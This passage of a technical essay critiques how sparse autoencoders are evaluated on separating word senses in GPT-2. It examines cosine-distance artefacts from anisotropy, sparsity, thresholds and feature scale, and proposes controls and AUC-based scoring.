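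In another test, with 20 nouns from Wikipedia, accuracy was 83.6% using sense-blind neurons and 89.8% using the most selective neurons. Some of the 83.6% may come from guessing the more common sense. The result may also mean that the sense can be identified from many neurons together, even when each differs very little between senses. If so, a search for individual sense features would miss part of what the model represents.

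Ait Hou and Hwa also replaced groups of neurons with their average values and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. They did this for 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group:

| Neurons replaced | Change on sense A sentences | Change on sense B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
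| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The neurons selective for sense B clearly matter for that sense. The result for sense A is weaker, because replacing its selective neurons changed perplexity by 0.55, less than the 0.64 from replacing random neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa acknowledge that the effects are small and rely mainly on the similarity comparisons.

They also report that word identity lies mostly in a few directions, and that removing 20 of these from GPT-2's neuron space reduces the amount by which similarity for shared words exceeds similarity for shared meanings from 0.119 to 0.047. This result needs checking, because their other figures have similarity rising by 0.019 for shared words and falling by 0.054 for shared meanings, which would increase the difference to 0.192.

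The study is also relevant to Minegishi and colleagues' suggestion that polysemantic activations may come from polysemous words. Among pairs of inputs that activated apparently polysemantic neurons, about 57% shared a word. But Ait Hou and Hwa used only polysemous words, so the share in ordinary text could be very different. They also don't report the four-way comparison for whole sparse codes, which would show directly how much of the distance between codes depends on the word, the meaning and the context.

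### Why a distance of 1 is not the ideal

If GPT-2 represents two uses of "space" as partly alike because they are the same word, a faithful code should preserve some of that similarity. Codes at the largest possible distance from each other would then overstate how differently GPT-2 represents the two uses.

Imagine an SAE that represents each use of "space" with three equally strong features, one for the word, one for its sense and one for the topic of the sentence. Two uses with different senses and topics share only the word feature, so their cosine is 1/3 and their distance is 0.67. Two uses with the same sense but different topics share two features, so their distance is 0.33. This table compares that SAE with two others:

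| Features active on each use | Different-sense distance | Same-sense distance |
|---|---|---|
| Word, sense and topic | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Sense and topic | 1 | 0.50 |
| One feature unique to the sentence | 1 | 1 |

If researchers compare the SAEs only on different-sense pairs, the one with the most informative code ranks last. The one with a separate feature for each sentence ties for first, although its codes contain no information about which uses share a sense.

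An SAE can give two senses of a word codes that are at a cosine distance of 1 and still reconstruct the activations well. For example, it could learn one feature for "space" as the region beyond the Earth and another for "space" as a gap, with both decoder directions including what the two uses have in common. The L1 penalty encourages this. If the word and the sense have perpendicular directions of length 1, building their sum takes a total strength of 2 with two separate features, but only about 1.41 with one combined feature. The codes would then contain no sign that the two sentences share a word, although the activations do, which is a drawback for anyone who wants separate features for the word and its sense.

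How much similarity should remain is an open question. The answer depends on the model and the layer. Ait Hou and Hwa's results suggest that a shared word affects similarity more in early layers than in late ones.

### Senses that shade into each other

For many words, it is doubtful that two uses either share a sense or don't, though the argument so far depends on this. Trott and Bergen looked up each of their words in two dictionaries. For "drill", one dictionary listed the tool and the training exercise as unrelated words, and the other listed them as senses of one word. Neither dictionary separated a "best-selling novel" from a "thick novel", although the first phrase is about a work and the second about an object. Trott and Bergen left "novel" and two similar words out of their final dataset.

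Related senses also vary in how close they are. The senses of "chicken" in "pet chicken" and "roast chicken" are obviously connected, while those of "act" in "desperate act" and "magic act" have much less in common. Haber and Poesio, in *Patterns of Polysemy and Homonymy in Contextualised Language Models*, asked people to judge the similarity of such uses and found a continuum from identical meanings to unrelated ones. A good representation of "chicken" should probably place the animal and the meat fairly close together, but a test that rewards the largest distance for every different-sense pair would penalise that closeness.

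Sense labels are still useful. In the English ratings, the sense label and the distinction between homonyms and related senses together explained 66% of the variation, while the cosine distances from BERT and ELMo together explained 37%. In Spanish, the sense label alone explained 61%, and BETO's distances explained 36%. People seem to group uses into senses, even if the boundaries are fuzzy.

Homonyms are the safest starting point for an SAE test, because few people would dispute that the two meanings of "bat" are different. RAW-C has 38 homonyms, which give 152 different-sense pairs and 76 same-sense pairs. In sentences such as "He saw a fruit bat", the clue comes before the target word, so GPT-2 can use it even if the target word isn't repeated at the end. For related senses, human ratings are a better standard than a yes-or-no label, because they allow the distance between the senses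 of "chicken" to be smaller than the distance between the senses of "bat".

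## Can distances in two different spaces be compared?

The second premise is that a distance of 0.6 between two sparse codes indicates more separation than a distance of 0.3 between two activations. Cosine distance is calculated the same way in both spaces, but typical distances differ. At layer 4 of GPT-2 small, the activations of two randomly chosen tokens are about 0.45 apart on average, while two unrelated codes can easily be 0.98 apart. An encoder can also increase the distance between two uses of "space" in several ways unrelated to the word's meaning.

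### A large shared component

The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) each have length √10, and their dot product is 9, so their cosine is 0.9 and their cosine distance is 0.1. Subtracting (3, 0, 0) from both leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are perpendicular and have a cosine distance of 1. The subtraction increased the distance tenfold without adding any information, since adding (3, 0, 0) back recovers the original vectors.

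Activations are much like the first pair because they are anisotropic. The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen tokens, which would be 0 if the directions were spread evenly. Ethayarajh found an average of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 in the last layer. A cosine that looks high can therefore be below average for its layer. If random words have an average similarity of 0.99, two uses of one word with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair.

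Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of this effect to a few "rogue dimensions". Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens to find which dimensions contributed most. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the average similarity was 0.549, and three of the 768 dimensions contributed 72% of it. When they removed the five largest contributors, the average was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four language models they tested.

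Many newer models are more anisotropic than GPT-2 is at layer 4. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average similarities above 0.85 in the middle layers of models from five families, and of 0.99 or more in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. XGLM-4.5B is an exception, dipping to 0.57. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), the lowest average in any layer was 0.74 for CodeLlama and 0.94 for StarEncoder. The researchers subtracted the mean activation (centring) before computing any other cosines.

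A simple model shows how much centring alone can increase distances. Suppose every activation has length 1 and is the sum of a shared mean vector and a deviation perpendicular to it, and that all the deviations are equally long. Let *m* be the average cosine of random pairs, which in this model is the squared length of the mean vector. For two activations a₁ and a₂ with deviations e₁ and e₂,

cos(a₁, a₂) = m + (1 − m) cos(e₁, e₂)

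and therefore

centred distance = original distance / (1 − m)

Centring multiplies every distance by about 2.2 when m = 0.549. The factor rises to 8.7 when m = 0.885, the value Timkey and van Schijndel measured in GPT-2's last layer, and to 100 when m = 0.99. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also uses 1 − m to put cosines from different models on a common scale.

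In this model, centring multiplies all distances by the same number, so it does not change which pairs are closest. Real activations fit the model only roughly. At layer 4 of GPT-2, cosines computed without the three most dominant dimensions still explained about 78% of the variation in the original cosines, so these dimensions act largely like a constant added to every pair's cosine. In the last layer they explained only 23%, and removing three dimensions there largely changed which tokens looked similar.

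The encoder that Minegishi and colleagues used begins with a subtraction of this kind, that of the learned offset b_dec. Training does not force b_dec to equal the mean activation, but it does favour storing the shared component there, because the L1 penalty applies to feature strengths and not to the offset. An encoder without this step can achieve the same result. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, describe SAEs that compute σ(W_enc x + b_enc), with no b_dec inside the brackets. Since

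W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec),

training can simply put the correction into b_enc. The histograms in the original experiment therefore compare activations that include their shared component with codes from which the encoder has probably removed much of it.

Centring does not correct for directions along which activations vary enormously. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction, and in GPT-2 the share was 97%. The cause is a small number of huge values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of the text. Leaving out the first position reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen2.5 7B. The repeated word in the SAE test never comes first, so the mean and variance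 used to correct its activations should also leave out first tokens.

### Sparse codes of unrelated words

Sparsity gives codes much more room to differ. Suppose that each code has *k* active features out of *M*, all equally strong and chosen at random. A feature that is active in one code has a probability of k/M of being active in the other, so the two codes share k²/M features on average. If each strength is 1, the squared length of each code is *k*. The expected cosine is then

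(k²/M) / k = k/M

For the SAE with 24,576 features and an L0 of 531, two such codes share 11 or 12 features on average. Their cosine is about 0.02 and their distance about 0.98, whatever the words mean. The SAE in the distance experiment had 98,304 features. The paper does not report its L0, but if it was also 531, the expected distance would be above 0.99.

Unequal strengths increase the distance further. If the strengths vary independently, the cosine is roughly k/M times the ratio of the square of the average strength to the average of the squared strengths, which is never greater than 1.

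Two uses of "space" are related, so their codes will share many more features than chance predicts. The calculation gives the upper end of the scale, which is the distance between unrelated tokens. If a pair's distance were exactly half that of unrelated tokens in both spaces, then at layer 4 of GPT-2 small it would be about 0.23 between the activations and 0.49 between the codes. Comparing only these two numbers would suggest that the SAE had doubled the separation, although the pair is halfway along the scale in each space.

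One score Minegishi and colleagues used is the share of different-sense pairs whose strongest features differ. They calculated that an SAE with random outputs would get almost every such pair right, and advised against relying on this score alone. Average cosine distance on different-sense pairs has the same weakness.

### Rectification and thresholds

It is tempting to blame ReLU for pushing codes apart. On its own, it does the opposite. Take an encoder with a very large number of random directions and no offsets, so that each feature is active on half of all possible inputs. If θ is the angle in radians between two inputs, the cosine between their codes approaches

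cos′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

When the cosine between the inputs is 0.90, θ is 0.451 and cos′ is about 0.91, so the distance shrinks from 0.10 to 0.09. The codes are never farther apart than the inputs, because

cos′ − cos θ = (sin θ − θ cos θ) / π

and the right-hand side is never negative for angles between 0 and π.

The increase comes from thresholds. With a negative offset in the encoder, a feature is active only if the input lies fairly close to the feature's direction, so a small rotation of the input can switch it off. The last column of this table uses the same random directions, but with an offset that leaves each feature active on 2.16% of inputs, the rate implied by an L0 of 531 out of 24,576 features. The values come from numerical integration and assume that all input vectors have the same length.

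| Distance between inputs | Distance between codes, no offset | Distance between codes, 2.16% of features active |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

An untrained dictionary can therefore nearly triple a small distance, even though its directions are random and it has learned nothing about word senses. Each code distance in the table depends only on the distance between the inputs, and the pairs have the same order whether they are ranked by code distance or by input distance.

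The table also shows a limit of the same-sense control. Suppose same-sense pairs are 0.10 apart and different-sense pairs are 0.50 apart when they enter the encoder, a sense gap of 0.40. After encoding with the random dictionary, the distances are 0.29 and 0.83, a gap of 0.54. The gap grows by about a third without any training, so a larger gap between codes does not alone show that an SAE has learned to separate senses. The comparison needs a random dictionary as well as same-sense pairs.

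### The scale of each feature

The distance between two codes also depends on the units in which the SAE measures each feature. Multiply a feature's strength by 2 on every token and halve the length of its decoder direction, and the product of the two stays the same. The reconstruction does not change at all, but the cosine between codes does. In this example, two codes share their first feature and differ in the others:

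| Scale of the first feature | First code | Second code | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | (0.5, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Original | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Doubled | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed the same freedom in recommender systems. Their models represent users and items as vectors and use the dot products to make predictions. With one common training objective, multiplying each dimension of the user vectors by some number and dividing the same dimension of the item vectors by it gives an equally good model with the same predictions, but it can completely change the cosines between items. In one extreme case, a valid choice of scale gave every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. A second objective, which penalises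 the two sets of vectors separately, removes this freedom, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting scale is the best one for measuring similarity in meaning.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replied that the problem comes from training objectives that leave the scale free, and proposed holding the length of each vector at 1 during training. Dividing by the length after training does not undo the changes in angle caused by stretching some dimensions more than others. Computing a cosine includes this later division, so the cosine does not depend on the overall length of a code, but it does depend on the scale of each feature within it.

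Researchers usually set the scale of an SAE's feature strengths by convention. Minegishi and colleagues fixed the length of each decoder direction at 1, which rules out rescaling, so a strength measures how far the feature moves the reconstruction. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), the L1 penalty instead multiplies each strength by the length of its decoder direction. Rescaling a feature then changes neither the penalty nor the reconstruction, so training leaves the scale undetermined. Before computing distances for such an SAE, researchers should multiply each strength by that length to give the codes the same units as those of an SAE with unit-length directions.

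Using unit length makes the calculation reproducible, but there are other options. Dividing each feature's strength by its typical value when active would also be reasonable, and would give features that are usually weak when active more influence on the distance.

Activations raise the same question. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that any invertible linear transformation preserves the information in a set of vectors, but most change their cosines. In *Comparing in context*, Apallius de Vos, van den Boogerd and colleagues (2022) trained a matrix to transform word vectors so that their cosines matched human similarity ratings, and tested it on pairs held out from training. For GPT-2's vectors for items of clothing, the correlation with the ratings rose from 0.349 to 0.501. The language model itself had not changed, so its low original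 score was partly due to how similarity was measured. A small cosine distance between two activations is similarly weak evidence that GPT-2 "struggles" to tell two senses apart.

### Overlapping decoder directions

Cosine distance between codes treats any two different features as having nothing in common, even if their decoder directions are nearly the same. Let G be the table of dot products between all pairs of decoder directions. Leaving out the offset b_dec, the dot product of two reconstructions is

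f(a₁)ᵀ G f(a₂)

The dot product of the codes is f(a₁)ᵀ f(a₂), which is what remains if G is the identity matrix. G can be the identity only if all the decoder directions are perpendicular, and a 768-dimensional space cannot contain 98,304 perpendicular directions.

Suppose one feature is active when "space" means outer space and another when it means a gap, and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If no other features are active, the codes are at the maximum distance of 1 because the two senses use different features, but the reconstructions without b_dec are only 0.1 apart.

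Trained SAEs vary in how often they do this. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* compared each feature with its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. The nearest neighbours were closer than random directions, but few were extremely close. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 features whose cosine with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In SAEs for the image model Inception-v1, a larger share of features had such close neighbours. The dictionary that Minegishi and colleagues trained on a small set of repeated sentences might also have more of these features than usual, which would be easy to check by counting them.

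One remedy that Steck and colleagues propose for recommender systems is to map the learned vectors back into the original space and take the cosine there, which avoids the problems of overlap and scale. For an SAE, this means measuring the distance between the two reconstructions, which have 768 dimensions like the activations. If the reconstructions are accurate, their distance must be close to the distance between the activations. If the distance between the codes is larger, the increase then comes from how the SAE represents the information, because the information itself is nearly the same.

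An SAE's reconstruction has to be accurate in the low-variance directions as well as the dominant one. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen2.5 7B's activations but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The differences between word senses could lie largely outside that direction.

### Features active on most tokens

Some features instead make codes more similar. SAE features are supposed to be rarely active, but many SAEs contain some that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. When two codes share one of these features, it adds to their dot product, whatever the words are.

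The effect can be large. If 100 of the 531 active features in the earlier random codes, which have 24,576 features in total, are the same on every token, the expected cosine between unrelated codes rises from 0.02 to about 0.20, and the distance falls from 0.98 to 0.80. The strength of shared features matters even more than their number. If two codes each have 50 unshared features of strength 1 and they share one feature of strength 10, their cosine is 100/150 and their distance is only 0.33.

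Sun and colleagues studied frequently active features, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, and concluded that most of them reflect something real in the model's activations. When they removed these features' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned very few frequently active features. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer features did not have this effect. Some of the frequent features tracked how far a token was from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Others tracked parts of speech or the direction of greatest variance.

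Features that track position are a particular concern for the SAE test because the position of the repeated word varies. Two codes may share a position feature because their sentences happen to be the same length, and may lie farther apart when the lengths differ.

Sun and colleagues also found that many frequent features come in opposite pairs. Feature strengths can't be negative, so the SAE needs one feature for each end of a line in activation space. Along that line, two activations at opposite ends have a cosine of −1 and so a cosine distance of 2. Their SAE codes share no active feature, so the distance between the codes is only 1, the same as for unrelated inputs.

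How an SAE represents a dominant direction can depend on its random initialization. Delisle and Tan trained several TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and compared the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the 50 had no close match in another run. A TopK SAE can build the dominant direction from one feature or from many different combinations, and its loss does not favour any of them. Adding an L1 penalty raised the share of these top features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. The penalty discourages combinations of features that point only partly along the dominant direction, because they need more total strength to build it. The SAE in the distance experiment used ReLU and an L1 penalty, and SAEs of this kind showed little of this instability in Delisle and Tan's tests. For TopK SAEs, researchers should repeat the distance measurement over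 several training runs.

An SAE that represents position well could thus have a lower average distance than one that ignores it. Leaving out features active on more than 10% of tokens, the cut-off Sun and colleagues used, would show how much those features affect the average. It would also discard real information, so the average is worth reporting both with and without them.

### The case for spreading vectors out

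A defender of the original experiment could accept all of this and still argue that an SAE is useful because it spreads vectors out. A large component shared by the raw activations may hide differences in meaning when we measure cosine distance, and an SAE that removes this component makes those differences easier to find.

Timkey and van Schijndel's results support the first half of this reply. For four sets of word pairs, they compared people's ratings of similarity or relatedness with the cosines between the models' vectors. Subtracting the mean and dividing each dimension by its standard deviation improved the match in all layers except some early layers of BERT. They used one averaged vector per word, so they tested different words rather than senses of one word, but raw cosine clearly obscured information about meaning.

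They also set individual dimensions to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In the last layer of GPT-2, the three dimensions that dominated the cosine had almost no influence on the predictions. Raw cosine can therefore depend mostly on dimensions that the model hardly uses, and a method that reduces their weight is an improvement.

The same results weaken the case for crediting the SAE. Standardising takes two lines of arithmetic and no dictionary, and a random dictionary with high thresholds spreads vectors out without training. In their survey, Shi and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. An increase in distance counts in favour of a trained SAE only if it is larger than the increase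 these simpler methods produce. Tests on actual tasks are needed to show whether the extra distance is useful.

### Controls on the geometry

Several controls, all using the same sentence pairs, would show where the larger distance comes from. Most need only the activations and SAE that researchers already have.

| Control | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Activations minus b_dec, or minus the mean activation | The shared component |
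| Standardised activations | Individual dimensions with very large variance |
| Whitened activations | Dominant directions that run across many dimensions |
| Random dictionary with the same size, L0 and input offset | Sparsity and thresholds without learning |
| Autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty | Learning without a pressure towards sparsity |
| Reconstructed activations | Feature scale and overlapping decoder directions |
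| Codes without features active on more than 10% of tokens | Frequently active features |
| Random pairs of tokens in each space | The upper end of each scale |

Subtracting b_dec is the simplest option and should come first, because the encoder multiplies the resulting vector by its matrix. If two of these vectors are already as far apart as their codes, the learned features have not increased the distance.

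Whitening is the strongest of the corrections to activations. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which it applies before training an SAE. The procedure subtracts the mean, finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently of each other, rotates the vectors so that these directions become the axes, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The rotation leaves cosines unchanged, so only the subtraction and the division change cosine distances.

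In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), whitening reduced the average cosine between random vectors from 0.821 to 0.002 for BERT. GPT-2's average was 0.997 before whitening. After whitening, the averages for all seven models were between 0.001 and 0.040, so the average cosine distance between unrelated vectors was at least 0.96. This is close to the 0.98 expected for unrelated sparse codes, although whitening doesn't learn any features.

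Whitening can also spread vectors too far, because it enlarges low-variance directions, which may contain mostly noise. If the mean and variances are estimated from 769 or fewer activations of 768 dimensions, whitening generally places those activations at equal distances from each other, whatever they represent. The SAE test has 1,112 pairs, or at most 2,224 activations, which is not many more, so researchers should estimate the mean and variances from a large separate sample of text.

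The random dictionary's encoder should receive the same centred activations as the trained SAE, and its thresholds should produce the same L0 on the test words. Otherwise a difference in centring or sparsity could look like an effect of training. Several random dictionaries are better than one, because any one set of random directions might be unusual.

Minegishi and colleagues have already trained an autoencoder without an L1 penalty. They reported that their SAE did better than this autoencoder on the strongest-feature scores, but they gave no cosine distances for the autoencoder.

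Researchers can divide each pair's distance by the average distance between random pairs in the same space. An activation distance of 0.23 and a code distance of 0.49 would then both be about 0.5. This makes the averages easier to compare, but the scales are still not fully equivalent, because thresholds stretch small and large distances by different factors. In the random dictionary above, a distance of 0.10 grew to 2.9 times its size, and a distance of 0.50 grew to about 1.7 times its size.

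All of these controls should include same-sense pairs. It would be evidence that a trained SAE has learned about senses if it increases cosine distance more than whitening and a random dictionary do, and if this extra increase appears mainly in the different-sense pairs.

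## Scores that use both kinds of pair

A random dictionary can widen the gap between average different-sense and same-sense distances by about a third without learning anything about meaning. A better score would measure how reliably the distance separates different-sense pairs from same-sense pairs (discrimination), and would not change when an encoder only stretches the distance scale.

### The area under the ROC curve

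This invented example has three pairs of each kind:

| | Activations | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sense distances | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Different-sense distances | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 |
| Average different-sense distance | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Gap between the two averages | 0.027 | 0.083 |
| Chance that a different-sense pair is farther apart than a same-sense pair | 8/9 | 6/9 |

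The codes have a larger average distance and a larger gap than the activations, but they separate the two kinds of pair less well. Comparing each different-sense pair with each same-sense pair gives nine comparisons. For the activations, the different-sense pair is farther apart in eight of them, and the exception is a different-sense distance of 0.04 against a same-sense distance of 0.05. For the codes, the different-sense pair is farther apart in six, because 0.60 is less than both 0.70 and 0.80, and 0.75 is less than 0.80. The gap between the averages is three times as large for the codes, but their same-sense distances cover a range ten times as wide (0.30 against 0.03), so the two groups overlap more.

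Statisticians call this chance the area under the ROC curve, or AUC (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic"):

AUC = P(d_different > d_same) + ½ P(d_different = d_same)

The name comes from a graph. Pairs with a distance above a cut-off are labelled "different", and the graph plots the share of different-sense pairs given this label against the share of same-sense pairs wrongly given it, for every possible cut-off. For the activations above, a cut-off just over 0.05 gives the label to two of the three different-sense pairs and no same-sense pairs. A cut-off just under 0.04 gives it to all three, along with one same-sense pair. The area under the resulting steps is 8/9.

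An AUC of 1 means that every different-sense pair is farther apart than every same-sense pair, and guessing would give 0.5. Ties count as half and could be common among sparse codes, because all pairs that share no active features have a distance of exactly 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the pairs by distance, so applying any increasing function to every distance, such as doubling or squaring it, leaves the AUC unchanged. With very many random directions and inputs of equal length, the random dictionary keeps the pairs in the same order as the centred activations it receives, so the two have the same AUC.

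Some of the other controls, such as standardising the activations or rescaling individual features, still matter because they can change the order of the pairs. If standardised activations reach the same AUC as the codes, the SAE has not improved discrimination.

The estimate also has some random error. With 556 pairs of each kind, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.016 if the pairs are independent. They are not, so the true standard error is probably larger. Resampling whole words instead of single pairs would estimate it better.

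### Comparisons within a word

Pooling all the words can hide good discrimination. Suppose the two uses of "space" are 0.10 apart in a same-sense pair and 0.20 apart in a different-sense pair, while the distances for "run" are 0.30 and 0.40. The distance orders the pairs correctly within each word, but the pooled AUC is only 3/4 because the different-sense pair for "space" is closer together than the same-sense pair for "run". Pooling can also make discrimination look better than it is if words with large distances supply more of the different-sense pairs.

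Calculating an AUC for each word and averaging the results removes the effect of word frequency, since each word is compared only with itself. This requires words that have both kinds of pair, as all those in RAW-C do. The Spanish dataset of Rivière and colleagues has at least six pairs for each noun. To compare layers, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts "same" or "different" from the distance. This also used both kinds of pair, but it pooled the nouns.

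Another option is the silhouette score, which needs several sentences for each sense. Let *a* be the average distance from one use of a word to the other uses in its group, and *b* the average distance to the uses in the nearest other group. The score for that use is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) use this score for words such as "current", which has different senses in physics, economics and geography. They calculate it for two subjects at a time. When three subjects are pooled, two that lie close together lower each other's scores, and a third that lies far from both looks better by comparison. The manual describes the method but reports no results.

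The silhouette score has two drawbacks here. Marques and colleagues group sentences by the subject of the Wikipedia article, so a high score could reflect the article's topic as much as the word's sense. The score also changes when an encoder stretches distances unevenly, even if their order stays the same. For example, if *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.50, the score is 0.80, but after the random dictionary stretches them to 0.29 and 0.83, it is 0.65.

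### Cut-offs tested on new pairs

The AUC covers all cut-offs, but a classifier needs a single one. Researchers should choose it separately for activations and codes, since typical distances differ, and then measure accuracy on pairs that were not used to choose it. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados did this in the original Word-in-Context paper, trying cut-offs in steps of 0.02 on the development pairs. Such steps would be too coarse for the last layer of some models, where even random words are only about 0.01 apart.

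This table shows results on the dataset's 1,400 test pairs. Every score except the human one comes from applying a single cut-off to cosine distance or similarity.

| Vectors compared | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, better of two versions | Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados | 57.7% |
| Average of all word2vec vectors in the sentence | Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados | 58.7% |
| BERT large | Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados | 65.5% |
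| BERT, average of top four layers | Liu and colleagues (2021) | 65.9% |
| The same after fine-tuning without sense labels | Liu and colleagues (2021) | 69.6% |
| Llama 2, word in its sentence | Liu and colleagues (2024) | 63.6% |
| Llama 2, word in a repeated sentence | Liu and colleagues (2024) | 68.1% |
| BERT large, standardised | Liu and colleagues (2024) | 71.0% |
| Llama 2, prompted for the meaning in one word | Liu and colleagues (2024) | 72.7% |
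| People reading the sentences | Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados | 80.0% |

The average of word2vec vectors treats the shared word like any other word and mostly reflects what each sentence is about. Its margin over guessing is still more than half of BERT large's original margin. A good score on these pairs can therefore come partly from topic.

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*. Repeating the sentence, which gives the second copy of the word its full context, raised accuracy by 4.5 points. Standardising the activations raised it in every setting, by 1.6 to 3.6 points, which is direct evidence that simple arithmetic, without an SAE, can improve how well cosine distance separates senses.

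In *MirrorWiC*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They made two slightly altered versions of each sentence and trained the model to give the target word similar vectors in both, while pushing its vectors away from those of words in other sentences. The training used no sense labels and pushed apart uses of one word in the same sense. Accuracy still rose by nearly four points, so spreading vectors out can improve discrimination between senses. This supports part of the case for SAEs.

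The same paper shows why the cut-off should be tested on new pairs. Before fine-tuning, BERT scored 68.5% on the development pairs used to choose the cut-off and 65.9% on the test pairs. Some of the drop may be because the test pairs are harder.

In a stricter test in *CALE*, Liétard and Loiseau (2025) chose cut-offs on pairs from SemCor and tested them on words and meanings that were not in the training data. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on same-sense and different-sense pairs, so guessing gives 50%. For two uses of the same word, the multilingual model XLM-R scored between 54.2% and 59.6%, depending on which layers were used. XL-LEXEME, a version of XLM-R fine-tuned on Word-in-Context data, scored 62.4%. Liétard and Loiseau's own models, fine-tuned to compare meanings both within and across words, scored between 65.9% and 67.2%. The same cut-offs had to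 work for both same-word and different-word pairs, so cut-offs chosen for same-word pairs alone might do better.

### Errors in the labels

Doubtful labels limit all of these scores. Suppose that a random share *e* of the labels in each group is wrong. If A is the AUC with correct labels, the measured AUC is

A(1 − 2e) + e

If one label in ten is wrong, a distance that orders every pair perfectly will score 0.90. These errors also shrink the measured difference between two representations, so a true advantage of 0.10 for the codes would appear as 0.08.

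In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou and colleagues had people review language models' mistakes on such pairs. Many reflected an ambiguous label or a different boundary between senses, and the models often drew finer distinctions than the labels. With the candidate senses listed, the best model reached 96.1% on pairs with coarse senses and 80.4% on pairs with fine ones. The coarse pairs cover only 20 words, but when comparing activations with codes, a few clearly ambiguous words may be more useful than hundreds of doubtful ones.

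### The strongest-feature score

Minegishi and colleagues call their whole set of tests PS-Eval, short for Poly-Semantic Evaluation. Its main score uses both kinds of pair, but it replaces the distance with a yes-or-no question: is the most active feature at the repeated word the same in both texts? The answers form a confusion matrix, in which "positive" means "same":

| | Same-sense pair | Different-sense pair |
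|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Different strongest features | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Minegishi and colleagues calculate five scores from the four counts:

- Recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of same-sense pairs whose strongest feature is the same.
- Specificity, TN/(TN + FP), is the share of different-sense pairs whose strongest features differ.
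- Precision, TP/(TP + FP), is the share of pairs with the same strongest feature that also have the same sense.
- Accuracy, (TP + TN)/(all pairs), is the share of correct answers.
- F1, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), is high only if precision and recall are both high.

Accuracy is the most useful of these scores here. The dataset has 556 pairs of each kind, so accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. This average is also the AUC, with ties counted as half, of a distance that is 0 when two texts' strongest features match and 1 when they do not.

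F1 is harder to interpret. An SAE in which one feature was the strongest on every token would label every pair "same". It would have a recall of 1, a specificity of 0 and an accuracy of 0.5, but its F1 would be 0.667. An SAE with an F1 near 0.667 may therefore not distinguish between senses at all.

### Results for different activation functions

Minegishi and colleagues report F1 and recall for several versions of the function σ. The two groups of pairs are equal in size, so specificity and accuracy can be calculated from these figures, as in the last two columns of this table for layer 4. STE stands for straight-through estimator, a technique that lets training adjust JumpReLU's threshold. The number after "STE" is the threshold at the start of training.

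| SAE | F1 | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.762 | 0.903 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| TopK, *k* = 384 | 0.655 | 0.620 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| TopK, *k* = 192 | 0.617 | 0.754 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| TopK, *k* = 96 | 0.649 | 0.881 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| JumpReLU-STE, 0.001 | 0.667 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| JumpReLU-STE, 0.0001 | 0.659 | 0.980 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Always answering "same" | 0.667 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

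Only ReLU has a higher F1 than always answering "same". JumpReLU-STE with a starting threshold of 0.001 gets almost the same result as that strategy, because both members of nearly every pair had the same strongest feature.
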